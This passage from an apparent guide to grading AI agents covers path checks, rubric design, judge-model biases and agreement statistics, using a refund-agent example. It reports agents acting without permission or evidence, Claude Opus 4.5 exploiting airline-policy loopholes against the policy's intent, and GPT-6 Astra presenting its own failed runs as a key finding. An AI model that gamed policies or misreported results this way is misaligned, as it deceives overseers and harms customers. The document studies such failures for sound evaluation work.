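BABA-Bench uses code to check each action as the agent takes it, including whether the agent has the patient's permission and evidence for what it is doing. In 1,974 runs by 14 models, agents reached every required outcome 921 times, but they broke a rule on the way in 254 of those 921 runs (28%). They lacked a necessary permission in 164 runs, acted or made a statement without evidence in 126, and did something prohibited in 88, with some runs having more than one kind of failure. Checking actions as well as outcomes also changed how the models compared. Claude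 Opus 5 reached every outcome in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each passed all the checks in 52.5%.

Path checks can also flag mistakes that harm nobody. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts rules from an agent's prompt and judges transcripts against them. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the system found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had a perfect outcome score. Across all of that model's runs, the most prominent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In other cases, the model did a sum such as $248 + $259 itself when the prompt required a calculator tool. But the system also found that another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without verifying their identity seven times. A total that counts all these violations equally doesn't show whether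 an agent is safe to use.

Cao and colleagues also used a judge model and found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model. Their count included false statements to customers as well as forbidden actions. People who reviewed 150 of the judge's findings agreed with 89% of them, so judge error can explain only a small part of the violations it reported.

The shop should therefore grade the path only where breaking a rule would matter even if the refund were correct, and write each rule as a restriction rather than a script. `identity_first` allows any steps in any order, as long as verification comes before the refund request. *Willful Disobedience* uses a related check, a list of forbidden transitions from one tool to another. If such a check compares only consecutive calls, an agent can pass it by making an unrelated call in between.

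Code cannot check some rules about the path an agent takes. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of BABA-Bench's grade because applying them requires judgement about the transcript.

### Good work that rigid checks failed

One of Wahi's checks tested whether an agent could find the passage in a contract that broke a rule. It compared the words in the agent's extract, A, with those in the passage a human reviewer had marked, B:

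overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is the number of different words that appear in both the agent's extract and the reviewer's marked passage, divided by the number that appear in either. An extract passed if the overlap was at least 0.50. But good extracts often leave out standard opening text or replace the middle of a long clause with an ellipsis. If the reviewer marks 60 different words and the agent quotes only the 24 that matter, the overlap is 0.40 and the extract fails. An extract that includes all 60 words except "not" has an overlap of 0.98 and passes. Wahi concludes that the threshold tested a formatting convention, not correctness. Lowering it would let some good short extracts pass, but also more extracts that miss the important words. A better check would have reviewers mark the essential words and require the extract to include them.

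CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic attributes the rise to a less constrained harness and to corrections of ambiguous tasks and grading faults, such as rejecting 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates the effect of the harness from that of the corrections. The benchmark's developers replaced their own agent harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, which raised the score to 78%. They then accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and removed one task because its data was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

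The harness therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points, and the corrections for 17. The split might have been different if the developers had corrected the grades first, because a grader can wrongly fail only right answers, and the old harness probably produced fewer of them. Not every model did better with the new harness; Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower.

The fault with numbers came from a tolerance that seems careful. The developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. With three runs, the usual formula is

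mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If all three are identical, s is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single value, so even a tiny rounding difference counts as an error. A minimum tolerance would have prevented this.

The developers hadn't noticed these faults earlier because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was built, so most failures were probably real. As agents improve, correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of the remaining failures, so a team should read those failures before concluding that the agent can't do the work.

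The grader was less clearly wrong in the flight-booking case from τ²-bench. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy flights, and an agent passed only if it refused to make one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how the model noticed that any passenger could pay to change cabin and that passengers in a higher cabin could change flights, so it proposed upgrading the cabin and then changing the flight. In some other runs, it cancelled the booking and made a new one. The policy's wording allowed these steps and the customer got the new flight, but the system card, a technical report published with the model, acknowledges that they conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody can change them would probably want the agent to fail.

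The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic rewrote the policy to explicitly prohibit every way of making a change. The original fault was therefore mostly in the criterion, which two experts could have read differently, and less in the code that applied it.

Anthropic also corrected other faults in the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, rose from 70% to 77.4%. The two models had looked equal on the original tasks but were about ten points apart on the corrected ones. Anthropic had an interest in the result because the test was of its own models. But Sierra, the company that created the benchmark, has since adopted fixes from several outside groups, including some from Anthropic.

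## Rubrics applied by a judge model

Some of the shop's criteria need a judge model or a person, because code can't check whether a customer would understand a reply or be misled by it about the policy.

### What a judge model receives and returns

A judge model works from a grading prompt, which contains a criterion, the output to grade, and any evidence the criterion refers to. For a reply about a restocking fee, the shop might send this:

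```
Criterion: If the refund is smaller than the price paid, the reply
           gives the amount deducted and the reason.
Order:     price paid $40, refund issued $36
Reply:     "Good news! Your refund of $36 is on its way."
Return:    a one-sentence reason, then PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN
```

The judge might return "The reply doesn't mention the $4 deduction" and FAIL. It needs the order record to identify the deduction. The reason helps developers find grading mistakes, and asking for it before the verdict can make the verdict more accurate. But a plausible reason doesn't prove the verdict is sound. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, warns that judges' explanations can be rationalizations and don't replace human review.

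Some tools also have the judge give a numeric score. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, a guide to the grader in a widely used testing tool, describes a judge that returns a reason, a score from 0 to 1, and a separate pass-or-fail field. If the judge fills in that field, the score affects the result only when the developer has set a minimum. Without a minimum, an output with a score of 0 still passes if the field is set to pass. If the judge leaves the field out and there is no minimum, any score above 0 passes.

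Suppose the shop asks the judge to mark each reply out of ten for being "clear and honest about policy". A clear reply with the wrong time limit could get a 7, and so could an accurate one that takes four paragraphs to reach the decision. If the average rises to 7.4 after a change, nobody can tell what improved. The prompt also doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7. Rao and Callison-Burch note that judges often give most outputs the same mark, such as 3 out of 5. A judge that grades several qualities together may also let one influence another, so a friendly tone can raise the mark for accuracy.

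### Criteria and weights for the refund agent

The shop can avoid these problems by splitting the standard into yes-or-no criteria and weighting each by importance. The table applies one such rubric to two replies. The first is the kettle reply, which promised $38 although the database contained no refund. The second correctly reports a $36 refund on a $40 order and explains the fee, but it doesn't state the decision until the third paragraph or say when the money will arrive.

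| Part of the standard | Criterion | Weight | Kettle reply | $36 reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The first two sentences give the decision and the amount of any refund. | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Clear | The reply says how and when any money will arrive. | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Clear | The reply explains any internal code or term it uses. | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Honest about policy | Every time limit, fee and condition matches the written policy. | 4 | Pass | Pass |
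| Honest about policy | If there is a deduction, the reply gives the amount and the reason. | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Honest about policy | If the shop refuses a refund but the policy offers an alternative, the reply mentions it. | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| None | The reply reports a refund only if the database contains it. | 4 | Fail | Pass |

The weighted score is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria passed / sum of all weights

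The weights add up to 20. The kettle reply passes criteria worth 16, so it scores 16/20 = 0.80. The other reply passes criteria worth 15 and scores 0.75. If the shop requires at least 0.80, it will send the kettle reply, which is false, and hold back the true one.

Rao and Callison-Burch's framework also allows negative weights, which subtract points when an output does something wrong. The framework still divides by the total of the positive weights, and it keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the shop replaced the last criterion with a penalty of 4 for a false claim, the kettle reply would score (16 − 4)/16 = 0.75. It would fail, but only narrowly, and lying about a refund would count as only slightly worse than leaving out a deduction.

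### When a criterion needs a veto

The shop could raise the weight of the last criterion until no false claim can pass. If the other criteria have a total weight R and the required score is t, an output that fails only the criterion with weight w scores R/(R + w). This is below t when

w > R × (1 − t) / t

With R = 16 and t = 0.80, the weight must be greater than 4. A weight of 5 would reduce the kettle reply's score to 16/21, or about 0.76. But if the shop later added two criteria with weights of 2 each, and the reply met both, it would score 20/25 = 0.80 and pass again. Someone would have to recalculate the weight after every change to the rubric.

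A veto is simpler. An output that fails the criterion fails the whole check, whatever its score. Anthropic describes three ways to combine grades: requiring a minimum weighted score, requiring every grader to pass, or mixing the two. The shop could use the mixed form, with vetoes on false refund claims and wrong policy terms and a minimum score for the rest. The score would still be useful for measuring progress because it can give partial credit. Anthropic points out that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

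The shop also has to report vetoed failures separately when it compares versions, because an average hides them. Suppose one version never makes a false claim but always forgets to say when the money will arrive, so every reply scores 18/20 = 0.90. Another version is perfect except that one reply in ten reports a refund that doesn't exist, and it averages higher, at 0.98.

An agent's work can meet most of the items in a rubric and still be unacceptable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the research group Epoch AI's own work and graded the results against the standard for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or returned their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can generate,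 so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Good writing or tidy code elsewhere in the report can't make up for a false finding. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees.

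False failures add up across vetoes, as they do across separate checks, so the shop should reserve vetoes for failures it would never knowingly send to a customer.

### Yes-or-no answers and graded scales

Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on three datasets. One of them, CHARM-100, contains 100 short chatbot conversations and six criteria of different kinds. Gemini 3 Flash, used as the judge, matched the reference labels 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On the four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the right level only 38% to 58% of the time, but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

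This doesn't prove that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than helpfulness, and a judge has more ways to miss the exact level when there are more levels. Naturalness scored higher than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64) on a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses on graded criteria. A language model also wrote both the conversations and their reference labels, and only 50 conversations were labelled a second time. Still, a yes-or-no criterion fits the shop's purpose better because it must decide whether to send each reply. With a scale, the shop would have to choose a cut-off, and errors of one level would matter most for replies near it.

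The sixth criterion was whether a response was too short, about right or too long. The judge identified 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose, so its coverage as a check for "not too long" would be 0.14. A word limit is crude, but on this evidence the shop shouldn't replace it with a general question to a judge about length.

### One call for each criterion

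Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, and Rao and Callison-Burch's framework goes further, making one call for each criterion. Separate calls prevent the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, and they let the shop give each call only the evidence it needs, such as the order record for a deduction or the written policy for a time limit. However, grading 100 replies on seven criteria takes 700 calls instead of 100, and using three judges raises that to 2,100. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments don't isolate the effect of separating the criteria, so they don't show how much the extra calls improve accuracy.

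Separate verdicts on each criterion can help a team improve an agent. In one experiment, a small model wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers. With a one-line instruction, its reviews scored 0.47 on a ten-item rubric. Another model then rewrote the instruction using the list of failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85, about the same as with an expert's instruction (0.82). When a different judge graded new reviews, the score still rose, from 0.58 to 0.74, but stayed below the 0.78 for the expert's instruction.

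### Unknown and not applicable

A judge that must answer yes or no will do so even when it lacks the evidence, so Anthropic suggests letting it return "Unknown". The team then has to decide how an unknown affects the score. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework can leave the criterion out, count it as zero, give partial credit, or treat it as a failure.

The kettle reply passed the criteria about deductions and alternatives only because neither situation arose. If the shop leaves out these two criteria instead of counting them as passes, the score falls from 16/20 (0.80) to 10/14 (0.71). Leaving out a criterion that carries a veto is more dangerous, because if the harness fails to give the judge the database record, every verdict on false refund claims could be "Unknown" and the veto would never apply. An "Unknown" on such a criterion should go to a person or count as a failure.

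### Reference answers and graded examples

A team can also give the judge a correct answer to compare with the output. This helps when the judge couldn't work out the answer itself, but it can lead to the same errors as text matching. In one of Wahi's cases, an agent and a human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services contract. The agent objected that the contractor couldn't control and deliver the target, while the reviewer had written that it belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the judge the facts that a reply must contain, such as "$36 refund, $4 restocking fee", instead of an example reply.

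Including graded examples in the judge's prompt can also help. RiceChem, the second of the three datasets, contains 1,240 student answers to university chemistry questions, with a human verdict on each criterion. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 78.0% of the human verdicts in the test portion without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 of the model's verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. In earlier research on the same dataset, a much smaller model trained on the graded answers reached 86.8%. A team with stable criteria and plenty of labelled outputs might therefore get better results by training a small grader than by continuing to improve a prompt.

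### Several judges

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they all make the same errors, the vote will still be wrong 20% of the time. Judges can easily share errors, especially if they are copies of the same model, so the gain is often smaller than it would be with independent errors.

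Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. On the same conversations, they also tested the effect of shuffling the order of the possible answers in the prompt and the effect of including three graded examples. The standard set-up used shuffling, the three examples and a single judge. The table shows how often each judge chose exactly the right label, and how many percentage points each change added or removed.

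| Judge model | Standard set-up | Without shuffling | Without examples | Repeated judges, majority or average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | −0.4 | −0.6 | at most +1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 51.0% | −4.3 | −2.7 | −2.0 to −4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4% | +4.6 | +2.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

A panel of all three models was right 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote the best one. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the small differences may be chance, but the 41-point gap between the best and worst judges is too large to be. A team should choose a good judge first, then test whether any of these settings help that model.

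A second judge can also show which criteria need attention. ResearcherBench, the third dataset, has 65 research questions and 931 weighted criteria for grading agents that search the literature and write reports. Rao and Callison-Burch applied it to three such agents with two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those asking for lists or depth. A team could rewrite the critical analysis criteria or have a person grade them more often.

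Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash gave higher scores. It gave OpenAI's agent an average of 0.77, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 0.62. If the shop changed its judge between two versions of the refund agent, a difference of that size could look like a large improvement in the agent. The gap between the top two agents was statistically significant under only one judge.

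### Comparing two outputs

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same request and chooses the better one. It can pick the clearer reply without a definition of "clear", so this can work for qualities that are hard to put into criteria. But the result doesn't show whether either reply is acceptable. If two versions of the refund agent both invent a refund, the judge will still choose one. Pairwise comparison therefore suits a choice between two versions that have already passed the vetoes. It doesn't work for deciding whether to send a single live reply, because there is nothing to compare that reply with.

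### A rubric for each request

The shop's seven criteria apply to any refund request. A rubric for the kettle task alone could be more specific, for example by requiring the reply to say that the customer will receive $38 and needn't return the broken kettle.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether such detail helps, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors. Judge models of several sizes scored one good and one bad response to each query, using either no rubric, 5 broad criteria, 37 more specific criteria shared between queries, or the criteria doctors had written for that query. The judges most often scored the good response higher when they used the query's own rubric. Broad criteria produced many ties because both responses met them.

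The test probably exaggerates the advantage. Dhole and Agichtein created the bad responses by having a model follow rubrics from randomly chosen other queries, so those responses were likely to miss what the query's own rubric required. A subtle mistake in a response that addresses the right problem would be harder to detect.

Writing a rubric for every query takes experts a long time, so Dhole and Agichtein also had a model, Qwen3-14B, write them. Given only the query, the model missed 56% of the doctors' criteria, by the study's similarity measure. Showing it rubrics from similar queries reduced this to 41%, but increased the share of near-duplicate pairs from about 13% to 17%. The rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from the doctors' rubrics also rose from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order.

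One of the queries came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. The doctors' rubric gave ten points for telling her that staff would arrange an urgent transfer if complications arose, and took away ten for recommending manoeuvres she could not perform on herself. The model's first rubric was vaguer, and some of its points had the wrong sign. It assigned −5 to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a judge that applied it literally would penalize a safe response. Such errors may help explain why the average score under the model's first rubrics was −0.04, compared with 0.37 under the doctors'. When the model was given similar rubrics as examples, its new rubric rewarded recommending transfer and penalized failing to recommend it, which counted the same quality twice.

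The shop can write a specific rubric once for each task in its evaluation suite and use it for every trial. For live requests, it would have to use its general criteria or rubrics that a model writes and nobody has checked.

### Errors that judge models make

The order of the options in the prompt affects many judges' verdicts. Suppose a judge compares two equally good versions of the refund agent, and in 20% of cases it picks the first reply regardless of quality. If the old version always comes first, it will win those cases and about half of the rest, or about 60% in total. The shop can run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

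**Length.** A judge model can score a longer answer too highly because extra detail looks like thoroughness. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework doesn't correct for this. It also detected verbose responses poorly, which shows that a judge can miss excess length even when the rubric includes a criterion for it. The judge's scores in that test were generally lenient, averaging 0.17 above the reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

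A judge model can overrate code that looks polished. Wahi had a judge rate software from 1 to 5. One service allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, so it would eventually crash under sustained load. The judge rated its robustness 4 and praised its conventional style and naming, while a human expert rated it 1. Another program contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, but the judge gave it a 4 and described the error handling as defensive. There the judge had noticed the relevant code but misjudged what it did, so telling it to read more carefully might not have helped. A separate criterion, such as "the service releases all the memory it allocates", would at least keep good naming from offsetting a leak, though the judge could still answer it wrongly.

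**Severity.** If a rubric lists the serious violations and their weights in advance, the judge only has to decide whether the agent found them, not which matters most. In one of Wahi's contract reviews, a clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal initial term of 36 months with automatic renewal. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. A human reviewer disagreed with the verdict because the term would have locked the customer in for three years, while the semicolon was only a typo.

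Wahi collected these cases while running such systems in production and chose them because they went wrong. They are examples of what a judge can miss and don't measure how often that happens.

### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may also favour output from the model it is built on. This matters to teams that use one model for both the agent and the judge, or that ask an agent to review its own work. An agent with this bias could discard a good human draft or stop revising its own poor draft.

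A judge may prefer its own output to something better because it favours its own style or because it can't recognize what makes the other work better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, and when that answer is its own, the mistake looks like self-preference. The study therefore used answers from models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of maths problems, this removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average, and 5 of 11 models no longer showed any. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, though, most of the models still favoured themselves.

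*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a different comparison on medical questions and found a more persistent bias. It compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the difference. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. The bias was no weaker without a rubric, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. The method can't rule out that a judge favours its own answer because it holds the same mistaken belief about medicine, but that would be equally bad for a team choosing a judge.

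A more capable judge may not reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Switching to another model from the same developer may not help either. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found a similar pattern among Qwen models, with a positive bias in 9 of 12 pairings of different models.

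The shop should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than the agent's. If it is comparing agents built on several families, a judge will be independent of all of them only if it comes from a family that none of them use.

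## Testing the checks against human verdicts

A judge model can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict, so the shop can't tell how often it errs just by reading its verdicts. The shop needs people to grade some of the same replies for comparison. According to *AI Evals*, a team can skip this step when code tests a condition directly, such as whether a refund exists. But the shop's word limit only approximates "not too long", so the shop needs human verdicts to check how well it does so.

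### Labelling replies and holding some back

*AI Evals* recommends labelling 100 to 200 outputs for each type of failure a judge has to detect. Suppose the shop wants to test how well its judge can tell whether a reply gives the decision in the first two sentences. The employee who handles refunds labels 200 replies, half of them bad. The shop puts 20 in the judge's prompt as graded examples, uses 90 for tuning, and keeps 90 as a **holdout**, a set that isn't used for tuning.

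The shop runs the judge on the 90 tuning replies, reads each reply on which the judge and the employee disagree, and changes the prompt or tries another model. They may also disagree because the judge lacked the order record or the employee mislabelled the reply. After the final change, the shop runs the judge once on the holdout and records the coverage and false failure rate.

The shop runs the judge on the holdout only once because every change made after reading results fits the judge more closely to those replies. If the judge does much worse on the holdout than on the tuning replies, it may be overfitted, meaning the changes suit the tuning replies but don't carry over to new ones, though small samples can also produce a gap by chance. If the shop changes the prompt again, it needs a new holdout for the next final test.

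When failures are rare, a random sample may contain too few to measure coverage. If 5% of replies are bad, 200 random replies will include only about ten. The shop can instead search where failures are likely, such as in long conversations or ones with repeated tool errors. Adding bad replies doesn't in itself bias coverage, because coverage is a share of the bad replies only. But if the search finds mostly obvious failures, coverage will look better than it is.

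### Agreement beyond chance

If 95 of 100 replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the employee 95% of the time and catches no bad replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of outputs on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each failed as many outputs as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

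In the earlier table of 100 refund replies, the employee labelled 20 bad, the check failed 24, and they agreed on 88. By chance, they would both fail 0.048 of the replies (0.20 × 0.24) and both pass 0.608 (0.80 × 0.76), so p_e is 0.656. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. A check that passed all 100 replies would agree with the employee on 80 of them, but its kappa would be 0.

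Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can lower a judge's score considerably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. If only 5% of replies were bad and the check kept its coverage of 0.8 and false failure rate of 0.1, kappa would fall from 0.65 to 0.39. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason. Its human annotators agreed on 49 of 50 cases in one set, but the labels were deliberately lopsided, which can make kappa very low even when agreement is high.

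*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa measures consistency between two graders, while a team choosing a judge wants accuracy against labels it trusts. The paper recommends the plain average of coverage and one minus the false failure rate, which combines the same two numbers as EvalGen's alignment score. For the check, this average is 0.85 regardless of how many replies are bad. The shop should still report the two rates separately, because missing a false refund claim and holding back a good reply have different consequences. Kappa is more useful for comparing two employees when neither employee's verdicts are the standard.

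### When the human graders disagree

A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable AI behaviour, the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59.

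Both judges performed about as well as another person would have, but the second result is less reassuring because experts whose scores correlate at 0.57 often disagree about an individual idea. A judge that performs as well as they do will also often disagree with any one expert.

How a study combines human verdicts can also change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority in only 51%. When experts split on a pass-or-fail question, either verdict matches at least one of them, so counting any match inflates the judge's agreement rate.

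When the shop's two employees disagree and rewrite a criterion, *AI Evals* advises them to relabel the replies that the change affects. If they still disagree, the expert decides and records why. The shop could also mark those replies as disputed and report the judge's errors on them separately, since a verdict that differs from the expert's may match the overruled employee's label.

Adding more model judges can't replace checking them against human verdicts. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared how people and models rated the relevance of documents to searches in Brazilian Portuguese. Kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 between models and 0.55 to 0.73 between people, but mostly from 0.41 to 0.60 between a model and a person. The models shared a tendency to rate documents as more relevant than people did.

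Good overall agreement with humans can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three LLM judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria.

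Agreement also varies with the type of text. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which compared reports on humanitarian emergencies, one judge's kappa was 0.76 on reports by professionals but 0.47 on reports by models. The shop should therefore test its judge separately on each criterion, using replies that the agent wrote.

### Six rounds of tuning a judge

Wahi tried to bring a judge's quality ratings of 54 code repositories closer to reference ratings. The judge rated each repository from 1 to 5. After each round, Wahi studied the ratings that didn't match and revised the judge's prompt.

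| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for code with one kind of memory leak | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

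Four rounds of rewording the rubric produced no gain. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric the same and only had the judge write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A plausible explanation is that a language model generates text in order, so reasons written after a score can't influence it.

But the numbers are too small to establish the size of the gain. The sixth round matched five more repositories than the fifth, and only three more than the first. Even if the new order corrected five ratings and spoiled none, all five changes would go the same way by chance about one time in 16. If it corrected more than five but spoiled some, the evidence is weaker. Each round was a single run, although Wahi found that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case. The average error was also lowest in the sixth round, which is some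 further support.

The reference ratings are a bigger problem because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to match those engineers rated the other 39, so the judge's score could have risen because the judge became more like that model. Putting the reasons first takes almost no effort, so the shop should try it, but it should measure the effect on replies that people have labelled.

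Rewording might still help despite the four failed rounds, since a test this small could miss a modest gain. But *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) also found limits to rewording. Clarifying rubrics without human labels made judge models agree more with each other but not with people. A team that tracked only the agreement between its judges would have mistaken this for progress.

Wahi also reports that when the tuning covered only 15 repositories, the judge matched 80% of their ratings (12 of 15), but the same prompt matched only 51.9% across all 54 (28 of 54). If the 15 were among the 54, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may be due to the labels, since a model had rated most of those 39. Still, a team that reported only the 80% would have greatly overstated how well its judge matched the ratings.

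### Correcting a failure rate for grader error

Once the shop has measured a check's errors, it can estimate how many replies are bad in a batch that nobody has labelled. Let b be the true share of bad replies, c the coverage and f the false failure rate. The check fails a share c of the bad replies and a share f of the good ones, so the share it fails in total is

q = c × b + f × (1 − b)

Rearranging this gives q = f + b × (c − f), and therefore

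b = (q − f) / (c − f)

With c = 0.8 and f = 0.1, if the check fails 24% of a new batch, the estimate is (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.20. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to judge models.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately c and f are measured. The shop measured f on 80 good replies, and the check wrongly failed 8 of them. If it had wrongly failed 12, f would be 0.15 and the estimate would drop to 14%. If it had wrongly failed 4, the estimate would rise to 25%. The estimate can be negative if q is smaller than f, in which case the true share may be near zero or the measured f may be too high.

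Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If n is the number of replies in the new batch, and m_bad and m_good are the numbers of labelled bad and good replies, the approximate variance of b is

[q(1 − q)/n + b² × c(1 − c)/m_bad + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m_good] / (c − f)²

The square root of this is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table applies the formula to a batch of 1,000 replies, keeping the estimate at 20%.

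| Bad replies labelled | Good replies labelled | 95% interval for the true bad share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10% to 30% |
| 40 | 40 | 8% to 32% |
| 80 | 320 | 14% to 26% |

Equal numbers of good and bad labels give a wider interval here than 20 and 80 do. Most of the batch is good, so an error in f affects the answer more than an error in c. Having the judge grade more replies would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

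The shop might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If its 100 labelled replies were a random sample of the batch, counting the 20 bad ones would give an interval of about 12% to 28%, narrower than the corrected estimate's interval. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

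For a check like the shop's, the correction saves work only if the shop can reuse c and f on later batches. It can do so even if the share of bad replies changes, as long as the check's error rate on good replies and its error rate on bad replies both stay the same. But a new model or prompt can produce failures that are harder for the check to detect.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing the same judge error rates for different models can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

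The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its c − f was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any error. Measuring the rates separately for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine the result, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 15 points.

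The shop should therefore have people label some replies from each new version of its agent before applying the correction. If c − f is small or clearly differs between versions, the shop should use the human labels instead.

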